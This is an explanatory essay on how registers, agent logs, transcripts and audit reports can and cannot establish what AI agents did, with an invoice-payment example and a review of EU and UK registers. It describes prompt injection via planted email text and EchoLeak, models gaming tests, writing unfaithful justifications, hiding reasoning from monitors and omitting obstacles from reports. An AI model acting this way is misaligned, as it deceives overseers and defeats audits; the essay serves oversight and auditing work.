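# What registries, audit logs and record-keeping can and cannot reveal about AI systems

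## The kinds of record kept on AI systems

People outside an AI system learn about it mainly through registers, logs and audit reports. Governments run public registers of AI systems, and companies keep inventories of the models they use and logs of what those models do. Investigators read both government and company records after an accident. Most inquiries are about whether a certain system exists or what it did. How much a record can settle depends on who wrote it, when they wrote it, and what they stood to gain or lose by its content.

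AI agents make the second question harder. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so it can take actions such as sending an email, changing a file or paying a bill, as well as produce text. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) defines an agent by the non-deterministic process, typically a language model, that drives its behaviour in whole or in part. The paper is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, and has no formal standing yet. Nobody can deduce what such an agent did by reading its program, so finding out requires a record made at the time.

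Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. The agent is allowed to make payments of up to €5,000 on its own, but the finance manager, Anna Keller, must approve anything larger. On 3 March the agent pays a furniture supplier €7,400. In April an internal auditor asks whether Keller approved the payment.

### Declared, observed and derived records

A declared record contains what someone has stated about a system. The most familiar kind is the register, a list of systems, models, hardware or organisations in which each entry rests on a declaration. Company inventories, filings with a regulator and an agent's configuration file are also declared records. The organisation that owns or runs the system nearly always writes the record, either before the system starts operating or when a filing is due. A full entry can bring questions and duties, which gives the organisation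 a reason to leave things out. It also has a reason to describe its controls generously, since customers and regulators like to read about human oversight.

The inventory entry for the invoice agent might read "payments up to €5,000; human approval above". This shows what the company intended, but not what happened. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example with the same limit. A firm's agent emails documents, and its configuration lets it write to any address and includes an approval step. An auditor can tell from the configuration that the agent could email anyone, but not whether a person approved the emails it sent in March, because the configuration doesn't record emails.

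Machines write observed records as events happen or shortly after. A log is a time-ordered record of events. A transcript records one agent run, including its inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and results. Network and hardware telemetry, which measures traffic, power or processor load, is also an observed record.

"Observed" records are less neutral than the word suggests. The transcript is usually written by the harness, the program that runs an agent and passes messages between the model and its tools. The harness's designers chose what it records, probably with debugging in mind. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen frameworks for building agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that current traces rarely show retries, fallbacks, approvals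 and hand-overs between agents as identifiable phases, although these are often the steps an auditor wants to see. Telemetry tends to come from a more detached party, such as a network operator that measures traffic for billing, but it shows volumes and addresses and little about purpose.

Several organisations may shape one log. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes agent developers responsible for building the logging, and deployers, who put the agent to use, responsible for configuring and protecting it. Where several agents work together, whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates them, is responsible for keeping their trails coherent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) assessed activity logs together with real-time monitoring and agent identifiers. An identifier indicates whether an AI agent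 is involved in an interaction, and which one, but it works much like a declaration attached to each action and can be wrong in the same way.

A derived record, such as an audit report, incident report or compliance certificate, contains conclusions that someone has drawn from other records. Its author may be an outside auditor paid by the audited company, or the company's own staff while the company's liability is still undecided, and either may write months after the event. The author can add interviews and judgement but cannot recover data that no log captured.

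Dai and colleagues tested how well three language models from different vendors and a panel of volunteers could interpret records of coding-agent runs. The models named the fault that the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of the main set of runs. The researchers then altered 115 records in one place each. The model that best separated altered copies from clean ones flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones as altered. The human panel, by majority vote, flagged 37% and 10%. Each model also overstated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of its evidence rested on anything beyond the agent's own words. Professional auditors might do better than volunteers. Still, a report can be right about what went wrong and mistaken about how well its sources support it, so it helps to check which records its author used and who wrote them.

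### Terms for actions, permissions and their records

An *observation point* is a place in a system where something records events. Infrastructure without one is *uninstrumented*. If someone at the company connects the invoice agent to a second bank account through a script that logs nothing, payments from that account do not appear in the company's payment log. The position of the observation point also matters. Kühlewind and Birkholz want an action to be recorded at the boundary where it took effect, which for a payment is at the bank, and they want the record to reflect the request as it arrived there rather than as the agent reported it.

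A *state change* is a change in stored data or configuration, such as a new balance, file or permission. The €7,400 payment lowers a balance and marks an invoice as paid. Permissions are also state. If someone had raised the agent's limit to €10,000 on 2 March and restored it on 4 March, the payment would not have needed approval, but an auditor who looked up the limit in April would see €5,000 and wrongly report a breach. For this reason, Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a separate record for every change of permission, with the previous state, the new state, the trigger and the person or system responsible. An auditor can then read those records in sequence and work out which permissions were in force at any moment of a run.

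An *authorisation record* shows who permitted which actor to do what, under which conditions and until when. Weaker records are easily mistaken for one. In Zhao's case, the firm's policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment beforehand, through a server that issues permissions, each tied to a recipient and a file. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation that a user apparently clicked in the chat window, but the server's log, which the case assumes is complete for the period, contains no permission. The email therefore broke the policy even if the user did click. The line "approved by A. Keller" is also a weaker record if the invoice agent's own interface wrote it. An entry in a separate approval system, made before the payment and naming the payee, the amount and the invoice, is much better evidence, though it would not show whether Keller had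 read the invoice.

An *audit trail* is a set of linked records that lets an auditor follow an action from its authorisation to its effect. The link is usually a shared identifier. If the approval, the tool call and the bank transfer all carry the same payment reference, the auditor can join them. Otherwise she has to match them by amount and date, and she couldn't tell apart two invoices for €7,400 in the same week.

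*Runtime enforcement* is a control that checks an action before it takes effect and can refuse it. A payment service that holds the €7,400 until it finds Keller's approval is enforcing the rule, whereas a log that shows the missing approval the next morning is only evidence that someone broke it. The strictest form of runtime enforcement, which checks every access and resists tampering, is called a reference monitor. The same component can both enforce rules and keep records. Nian and colleagues describe one that intercepts each action, allows or blocks it, and signs a record of the decision.

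### What one payment leaves behind

The invoice agent's payment of 3 March leaves records with four organisations. The company operates the agent and rents the underlying model from a provider.

| Holder | Records of the €7,400 payment | What they can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company, as operator | Inventory entry and spending limit; invoice received; transcript; entry in the approval system; entry in the accounts | The rule in force, the agent's steps, and the approval if someone recorded it | Whether the company's own staff or software left something out |
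| Model provider | Copies of the requests sent to the model and of its replies | What the model read and what it answered | Whether what it read was true, and whether the money moved |
| Bank | Payment instruction, evidence of authentication, time of execution, account entry | That €7,400 left the account, when, to whom and under which credentials | Who inside the company had agreed to it |
| Supplier | Order, invoice, delivery note, receipt of the money | What it charged for and what it received | How the company reached its decision |

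The bank has the strongest reason to keep good records. The European Banking Authority has stated that banks should keep records of a payment's authorisation, together with evidence that they applied the required customer authentication. Better Regulation's *Article 72 Evidence on authentication and execution of payment transactions* reproduces the EU rule that when a customer denies having authorised a payment, the payment provider must prove that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and entered in the accounts. These records concern the company's credentials, which the invoice agent holds legitimately, so the bank would authenticate a payment that Keller had never heard of exactly as it would one she had approved. Under EU law, the recorded use of a payment instrument does not by itself necessarily prove that the payer authorised the transaction. Kühlewind and Birkholz complain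 that payment logs in general record the execution but do not clearly link it to intent or approval.

The model provider has no stake in whether Keller approved an invoice, and it keeps its copy outside the operator's control. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their own ledger byte for byte. But a provider stores only what passed between the harness and the model. In another experiment, the same researchers changed failing test results to passing ones before the model saw them, and the record of the model's traffic contained the false results. A separate log of the processes that had run on the machine, with their exit codes, revealed the change. If the company's software told the model that Keller had approved the invoice when she had not, the provider's copy would contain the false approval.

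The supplier can confirm the sum and the date, but it has a financial interest in the payment. If the auditor suspects a false invoice, she must also check the supplier's papers.

Three outside organisations can help the auditor to establish that the payment took place, or what led the model to make it. For evidence that Keller approved it, she has only the company's own records, and the company has the most at stake. Those records are most reliable if a different team runs the approval system and the people in charge of the invoice agent cannot write to it. Zhao treats such a record as independent even when it is kept within the same firm.

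### Complete, unaltered, true when written

A record is reliable if it is complete, its entries were true when written, and nobody has changed it since. The claim that logs are "tamper-proof" covers only the last of these conditions.

*Completeness* means every event or system that should be in the record is in it. If the bank statement for March lists 41 payments by the invoice agent and the agent's log lists 40, the log is incomplete, even if all 40 entries are accurate and nobody has altered them. Entries can also contain too little detail to be useful. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records an agent's call to a database but omits both the query and the result. They call such an action covered but not recoverable. An auditor could not use a line reading "payment made", with no amount, to check compliance with the €5,000 rule.

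*Integrity* means that nobody has altered the record since it was written. If an employee opens the log in April and changes €7,400 to €4,700, the record loses its integrity. Engineers address this with *tamper-evident* logs, which make later alterations detectable but don't prevent them. A common method is the hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint computed from the entry before it. If someone changes an entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next one.

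No equally neat term exists for whether an entry was true when it was written. The closest is "occurrence", which auditors use for the requirement that recorded events really happened. If the harness writes "approved by A. Keller" on 3 March but Keller never saw the invoice, the entry is false from the start, and a hash chain will preserve the false entry unchanged.

Dai and colleagues showed by experiment that a hash chain can verify even when the record was false as written. They added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding agent, and then made aider falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

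Records can also be incomplete without anyone intending harm. SWE-agent, another widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked calls that the model had made, for this reason or a similar one. No one had altered those records, and nothing in them was false. Across five coding agents, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent. A reader who has only the record cannot tell whether it is one of them.

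The three questions therefore need different tests. To check integrity, the auditor can recompute the chain and compare the result with a fingerprint that another party has held since the record was written. To check completeness and truth, the auditor needs a second record from a writer that the first cannot control, much as a bookkeeper checks a ledger against a bank statement. Dai and colleagues compared harness records with a ledger kept outside the harness, under rules fixed in advance. They caught 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. Their tasks were coding jobs lasting at most seven minutes, so these rates may not hold for an agent that runs for weeks.

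Completeness matters most when a finding depends on the absence of a record. Suppose the auditor finds no approval for the €7,400 in the approval system. If that system's log is complete for the days before the payment, she can report a breach. If a storage migration destroyed the entries for 2 and 3 March, Keller may well have approved the invoice, and she can report only that the company lost the record that would have settled the question.

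## Deciding whether a record could show the fact in question

A record settles a question only if every sequence of events that would have produced it gives the same answer. The auditor can apply this test before interpreting the entries. The approval system that lost its entries for 2 and 3 March fails the test, because the log for those days would be empty whether Keller approved the €7,400 or never saw the invoice.

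The test has a short formal version. Let R be the set of runs that could have happened, where a run means the whole course of events, including what people and other systems did around the agent. The log is a function L from runs to records, so that L(r) is the record left by run r. A property P gives each run an answer, such as "approved" or "not approved". The auditor can read P from the log if, for any two runs r and r′ in R,

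L(r) = L(r′) implies P(r) = P(r′).

A record can show whether P is true only if P is true in every run that could have produced that record, or false in all of them. This condition can hold for one record and fail for another from the same system. An entry showing Keller's approval may settle whether Keller approved, even if the system sometimes loses entries, because losing entries does not create false approvals. An empty search result from that system does not settle it, because the entry may have been lost.

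Whether a record can show a fact depends partly on which runs the auditor counts as possible. If she includes runs in which an administrator forged approvals, even Keller's entry is inconclusive. She will nearly always have to exclude some possibilities, and her finding should state them so that anyone who doubts it knows what to check. For example, she could write, "Keller approved the invoice, assuming that nobody with write access to the approval system forged the entry."

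Another record helps only if it distinguishes runs that look the same in the existing records. Nian and colleagues prove a simple version of this for rules that a machine can check, such as "payments above €5,000 need prior approval". If the log never captures a field that the rule depends on, the result is "undecidable", however many events the log contains. Their proof requires the field itself to be logged. The same-record test is slightly less strict, because it allows a missing payment amount if the balances before and after the payment determine it. But if a field left no trace anywhere, later analysis cannot recover it.

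The function L also covers only what still exists when someone looks. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, report that Anthropic stored its models' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. With such a provider, an auditor who asks on 20 April about a payment made on 3 March may find that the copy that would have answered her question has already been deleted.

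A record that fails the test can still rule out many other histories. Between two runs that leave the same record k, however, the odds after reading it are the odds from before:

Pr(r | k) / Pr(r′ | k) = Pr(r) / Pr(r′).

If Keller approves nine in ten such invoices, the auditor who finds the log destroyed can still put the chance that Keller approved this one at about nine in ten. That estimate comes from Keller's habits, and the auditor should report it that way.

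### Two runs with the same payment log

Suppose the supplier emails an invoice for €7,400, and the agent compares it with the order and pays. In another run, the email also contains text that someone planted, telling the agent to treat the invoice as approved and pay at once, and the agent obeys. Both runs leave the same line in the payment log, with the date, payee, amount and invoice number. The log is therefore enough to establish that the agent paid, which it did in both runs, but not whether it was following the invoice or the planted text.

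Investigators outside Microsoft had a similar problem with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues point out that the public advisories fit at least two explanations. The model may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's requests, or it may have recognised them and complied anyway. To tell which happened, they would want the email as the assistant received it, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning text, the outputs and the change logs for Copilot's defences.

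A transcript with the full text of the email shows what the invoice agent read, which is enough to tell the two runs apart but not to establish why the agent paid. The same transcript could come from an agent that obeys planted text or from one that ignores planted text but has misread its spending limit.

### Which record could show which fact

Ezell and colleagues matched kinds of records to the causes they could help an investigator identify. User prompts and retrieved web pages can help identify causes in the circumstances of a run, such as an unclear task or a planted instruction. Change logs can help identify causes in design and training. Reasoning text, model replies and timestamps can help identify both kinds of cause, as well as errors in how the agent handled the task. The table below is arranged by fact instead.

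| Fact | Record that could show it | Condition under which it does |
|---|---|---|
| A system exists | Register entry; traces left with others, such as a model provider's bills | Someone can tie the entry or trace to this system and to no other software |
| Model version | Version identifier stored with each run | The identifier refers to one fixed model, not to a name that the provider reuses after updates |
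| Computation used | Processor telemetry; metered billing | The meters cover every machine involved, and someone can separate this job from others |
| Permission | Authorisation record and every later change to it | No change went unrecorded, and the clocks of the systems agree |
| Action | Entry at the boundary where the action took effect, such as the bank's | Only the agent could have used those credentials |
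| Data read | Stored model inputs and tool results | The log holds the content as the model received it, not just a file name |
| Output | The provider's copy of the model's reply | The provider made the copy before the harness could change the reply |
| Reason | Reasoning text together with comparison runs | The result changes when someone varies the supposed reason and holds everything else constant |
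| Effect | The state before and after the action | Nothing else changed the same state in between |
| Absence of an event | The log in which the event would have left an entry | The log is complete for the whole period and for every route the event could have taken |

The conditions fail in ordinary ways. If a clerk sometimes makes payments by hand with the agent's credentials, the bank's entry shows that the company paid, but not whether the clerk or the agent made the payment. If an agent uses a web browser, its logs may consist of screenshots. Ezell and colleagues note that these may not reveal whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. They want developers to record details of a tool's state before, during and after its use, such as the contents of a shopping cart, to establish the effects of using it.

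### Why absence needs proof of completeness

To conclude from an entry that an event happened, the auditor must rule out cases in which the system wrote the entry without the event. It is usually much harder to conclude from a missing entry that the event didn't happen, since she must rule out every way it could have happened without being recorded. Keller might have approved the invoice by phone, during an outage, or in an older approval system that nobody had switched off, and the log would be the same in each case.

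Claims that something never happened are often worded positively. "The agent stayed within its limit" means that it never exceeded the limit, and "all its emails went to customers" means that none went to anyone else. One reliable entry can refute such a claim, but entries that show no violation support it only to the extent that the log is complete. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a rule that a system may not write to the network after it has read from a file. Any breach occurs within a finite part of the run, and nothing that happens later can undo it. A partial log that captured both the read and the later write therefore proves the breach, but an auditor needs a record of the whole run to prove compliance.

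A log cannot by itself show whether it is complete. Nian and colleagues propose a measure of how many phases of a run the record covers, but they concede that the measure alone does not distinguish a phase that never happened from one that was not recorded. They suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase, and regard the problem as open. With markers, the approval system would record that it opened a check on the invoice at 10:40 and closed it at 10:41 without an approval. The log would then show the lack of approval explicitly, and a start marker without an end marker would reveal a gap.

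Markers cover only the routes that have them, so Keller's phone call would still go undetected. The auditor needs another source for the list of routes, such as interviews, the company's rules on who can approve payments and how, or a comparison with the bank's records. If she can't show that the list is complete, she should report only that she found no approval in the approval system for the days it covers. She doesn't have enough evidence to say that nobody approved the payment.

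### Facts that belong to no single run

Even a complete and truthful log of one run cannot show some facts, such as whether the planted text caused the payment. That depends on what the agent would have done in a different run, without the text.

Computer security has a precise concept for such questions, *noninterference*, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined in *Security Policies and Security Models*. One group of users does not interfere with another if what the first group does with certain commands has no effect on what the second can see. Formally, let w be a sequence of commands, and let p(w) be the same sequence with every command given by the group G deleted. G does not interfere with a user u if, for every w, u sees the same output after w as after p(w).

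In their example, a file does not exist at the start, and the commands that create, change or delete it do not interfere with u. The system will then always report to u that there is no such file, whatever other people have done with it. What u sees is a record, and a designer who protects secrets wants it to fail the same-record test for every question about what the others did. The designer therefore wants many different histories behind each observation, whereas an auditor wants those histories to agree on the answer.

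Clarkson and Schneider explained why nobody can check noninterference one log at a time. They describe a run as a *trace*, a sequence of states. Access control is a *trace property* because an auditor can check every operation in a single trace against the rights in force when it occurred. Noninterference is a *hyperproperty*, a requirement on the whole set of possible traces, because whether a trace is acceptable depends on whether the system could also produce a matching trace without the secret commands. A promise about average response time over all runs is also a hyperproperty, since one slow response doesn't show whether the average was met.

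Suppose the company wants to keep its cash balance secret from its suppliers. The invoice agent may read the balance to check that there is enough money, but nothing a supplier sees should depend on it. The auditor compares two runs.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice | €3,200, due in 30 days | €3,200, due in 30 days |
| Cash balance (secret) | €900,000 | €40,000 |
| Payment reaches supplier | Day 2 | Day 29 |

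Each log on its own shows nothing wrong. The agent read a figure it was allowed to read, paid the right sum on time, and sent the supplier no message about money. The problem appears only when the logs are compared, because the balance was the only input that differed and the payment date changed with it. A supplier who knows the pattern can tell when the company is short of cash, so the payment date works as a covert channel.

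One pair may not be enough, because an agent built on a language model can act differently on identical inputs. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that randomly outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. It can output 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a policy that the secret must not affect which outputs are possible. Another system always outputs the secret. If the secret is 1 and the log shows a 1, either system could have produced it. Many runs would tell them apart, and would also show that the random system leaks information about the secret despite satisfying the policy. If it picks each option equally often, its output matches the secret two times in three. For the invoice agent, the auditor should repeat the experiment many times at each balance and compare the spread of payment dates.

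Some breaches involve more than two runs. Clarkson and Schneider consider a system that splits a secret into k shares and may reveal some of them, but never all k across its runs. If each run reveals one share, an auditor who samples a few logs will find nothing wrong. And for some policies, no finite collection of logs can prove a violation. One such policy requires that for any two runs there be a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the publicly visible events of the other. If the auditor doesn't find the third run, it may not have happened yet.

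When a fixed number of runs can reveal a breach, a general method is to run that many copies of the system side by side and treat them as one larger system. The breach then shows in a single trace of the combined system. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, a later paper by Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, provides formal languages for such requirements. These languages can refer to several paths at once, whereas standard temporal logics, which describe how a system may behave over time, can refer to only one.

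Ordinary business logs rarely contain a usable pair, because two real payments differ in many ways. The auditor has to produce the runs herself on a test copy, with the same model version, settings and inputs as on 3 March. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include the exact version and, where they are not sensitive, the random seeds and temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's output varies.

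Even an exact copy may behave differently if the model takes the situation for a test. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (Exame, 2026) describes a November 2026 OpenAI study in which six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test. In real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%. These figures cover only what the models wrote, and suspecting a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does, but they are a reason to make the test copy look like ordinary work.

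### Written reasoning as evidence of reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This *chain of thought* is part of the transcript, and is often the only record that contains anything about reasons. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought plainly showed its plan to cheat by skipping software tests. If the invoice agent wrote "the email confirms approval, so the limit does not apply", the auditor would know that the planted text had reached the agent's reasoning and which step to examine. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers invest in monitoring this text alongside other safety methods, but warns that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that its usefulness may be fragile.

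The model generates its reasoning text as it generates any other output, and nothing guarantees that this text describes the computation behind the action. Researchers call the text *faithful* when it does. Anthropic tested faithfulness in April 2025 with a comparison much like the one above. According to Exame, Anthropic's researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers without mentioning the hints.

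These rates suggest that the absence of a mention is weak evidence that the planted text had no influence. Suppose the auditor thinks it equally likely that the text did or did not influence the agent, and the reasoning text contains no mention of it. If an influenced agent mentions the influence 25% of the time and an uninfluenced one never does, the probability of influence falls from 50% to 0.75 / (0.75 + 1), or about 43%. A mention would have been far stronger evidence of influence. This calculation is only an illustration, because rates will differ for newer models and other tasks.

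Not everyone accepts that an unmentioned hint makes the text unfaithful. In a paper of July 2026, also reported by Exame, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, other measures of faithfulness accepted more than half of the explanations that the hint test had rejected. This is a fair objection to how researchers score models, but it helps the auditor less. She wants to know whether the planted text mattered, and she can't readily learn that from written steps that don't name it, even if it shaped them.

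During 2026, developers reported that models' reasoning text was becoming less reliable as evidence. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little ability to shape this text on request, which OpenAI found reassuring. By September, its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was much better at it. According to *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* in Financial Express, when reasoning ran to 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra followed instructions to modify the text in 60.9% of cases, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI based these findings largely on tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and in its wider tests Astra broke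 security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI still called for ways to audit models that go beyond the chain of thought.

The trend probably has several causes. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two proxies for how much a model's written reasoning helps a monitor: how well the model performs without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Better initial training and some architecture changes improved performance without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but expects more capable models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning. The safety experts whom Fortune (2026) interviewed about Astra were also worried about architecture. They feared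 that other companies would copy Astra's "looped Transformer" design and take it further, until no human could follow a model's reasoning steps, though they did not necessarily think the design had made Astra itself harder to monitor.

In OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in thezvi's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both GPT-6.2 models were also more likely to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work, which matters to anyone who relies on an agent's own summary. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, based on its own testing, several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

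Seeing a model's reasoning can make a reviewer worse at spotting violations. In an AISI simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of runs in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor an explanation, and two models from one family may overlook the same problems. Other researchers found cases where the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

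The auditor should probably form a provisional view of the €7,400 payment from the email, the permissions and the bank's entry before she reads the reasoning text. She can then use the text to find leads, and test any reason it contains by changing only that factor in a new run.

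## Checking what a public register of AI systems leaves out

The company that runs the invoice agent lists it in an internal inventory that outsiders cannot read, so they have to rely on public registers. Suppose the company also uses bought-in software to rank job applicants, and its trade union wants to find out whether it does. The union searches a public register and finds nothing under the company's name. It would get the same result if the company had no such software, if the law didn't cover the software, or if someone had broken the law by not registering it.

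Six questions, taken in this order, help to separate these explanations.

1. *Who must register?* The duty may fall on the maker of a system or on its user, and many registers cover public bodies only. If the company had no duty, its absence means nothing.
2. *What counts as an AI system?* If a register covers only tools that "significantly influence" decisions, an owner can leave out a tool whose influence it considers slight.
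3. *What can the public see?* Some registers have closed sections, and some hide individual fields.
4. *Who verifies the entries?* Without a check, an entry shows only what someone declared.
5. *What happens to those who stay silent?* If nobody looks for missing entries, or the fine is small, silence costs little.
6. *How do people update or withdraw entries?* If they delete retired systems, the register cannot show what was in use last year. If they never delete any, it overstates what is in use now.

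Limits on a register's scope, definitions and publication create gaps even when everyone follows the rules. The union has to rule out these limits as the cause before it can treat a missing entry as a breach.

### The EU database after the 2026 Omnibus

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires the European Commission to set up a database of high-risk systems. Most of these systems serve purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and policing. According to the European Commission's *Article 71*, which gives the current text of the provision, most entries are made by the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, makes an entry only if it is a public authority or acts for one. The union therefore could not learn what its employer uses, even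 from a complete database. It might find the vendor's ranking software there, but it would need a contract or an invoice to connect the software with the company.

The public will be able to read most entries. Entries for policing, migration and border control systems go into a closed section that only the Commission and designated national authorities can open, according to Standard Intelligence's *EU database registration*. Providers register critical infrastructure systems nationally instead, according to Secure Privacy's *Register high-risk AI systems EU AI Act*. Article 71 makes the Commission the controller of the database and requires it to support the people who make entries, but does not require it to check that the entries are true.

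A provider can also decide that its system is not high-risk even though it serves an Annex III purpose. Article 6(3) allows this if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must still register the system. The Commission proposed abolishing this requirement in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, but the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps it and deletes two items from the public entry. According to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital-rights groups, these were the member states where the provider markets the system and the provider's reasons for exempting itself. The provider still has to name the condition in Article 6(3) on which it relies.

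The regulation's recitals justify the shorter entry as more proportionate. The provider must still document its assessment before it sells the system, and national authorities can ask to see it. This is a reasonable answer for the authorities. EDRi points out that if registration had been removed, the authorities would not necessarily have known which providers to ask. But the union has no right to see the assessment. If it finds the ranking software among the exempted systems, it can no longer see from the entry why the vendor thinks the exemption applies, or whether the vendor sells the software in the union's country.

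In December 2026, the union cannot yet search the database. Henning (2026) reported in July, in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, that the Commission would not set it up until the second half of 2027.

It is less clear whether providers already have to register. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the main high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus did not postpone Section 5, which contains the registration duty (Article 49), so, as Henning notes, companies may have had to register by 2 August 2026. But the rules that make a system high-risk and the exemption in Article 6(3) are both in Section 1, so a provider has a good argument that, until December 2027, it has neither a high-risk system nor an exempted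 one to register. Unless a court or the Commission settles the point, a missing registration is poor evidence of a breach.

Some systems may never have to appear in the register. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes Laura Caroli, a former co-negotiator of the Act, who said that hiring software released before 2 December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless someone substantially alters it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. So the union might search in 2029 for ranking software that its employer bought in 2026 and find no entry, although both the vendor and the employer had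 followed the law.

### Notification of the largest models

The AI Act has a separate procedure for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those so capable that their failures could affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model if its developer has not reported it. The procedure therefore depends less on declarations than the database does, but the Commission must first learn of an unreported model from another source. Registers of chips and data centres might help it find such models.

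The public will not see the notifications. The Commission must publish a list of the models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. A model could be missing from that list because its training stayed below the threshold, because its developer persuaded the Commission that it posed no systemic risk, or because its developer did not notify the Commission, and the list would not show which. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, its AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, so failing to notify has become riskier.

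### Government registers and self-reporting

British departments publish records of their tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the preceding year. The OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* later counted 125. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, an outside compilation, had 136 records from 73 public bodies by August 2026.

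These figures are a better measure of reporting than of AI use. Starting in 2024, departments had to publish records, which few had done before. That November, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, admitted that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough" the need for transparency about algorithms, according to Burges Salmon's *How is AI being used in UK government?* A later jump in the count may consist largely of older tools that nobody had reported.

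By the end of 2025, the government had met a target for completeness by publishing records of all in-scope tools that it had identified in departments as of March 2025. The OECD notes that this left out the departments' associated public bodies. The target also excluded any tool that a department had overlooked in March, so the government could report full success even if such tools existed. To check for such omissions, an outsider would need to know how departments searched for their tools and whether anyone repeated the search independently.

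The ATRS also covers only some of the AI used in government. In February 2026, the minister Ian Murray answered a member of Parliament who had asked whether the technology department kept, or planned to keep, a register of AI systems across government. According to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), he pointed to the ATRS and described it as covering tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public. An assistant that summarises internal papers may do neither. The standard is mandatory for departments, and for those of their arm's-length bodies that deliver public services or deal directly with the public, according to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*. For the rest of the public sector, including local councils, it is only a recommendation. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance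 for public sector bodies* also lets officials withhold information that could, for example, prejudice law enforcement, harm someone's commercial interests or help people to game a process.

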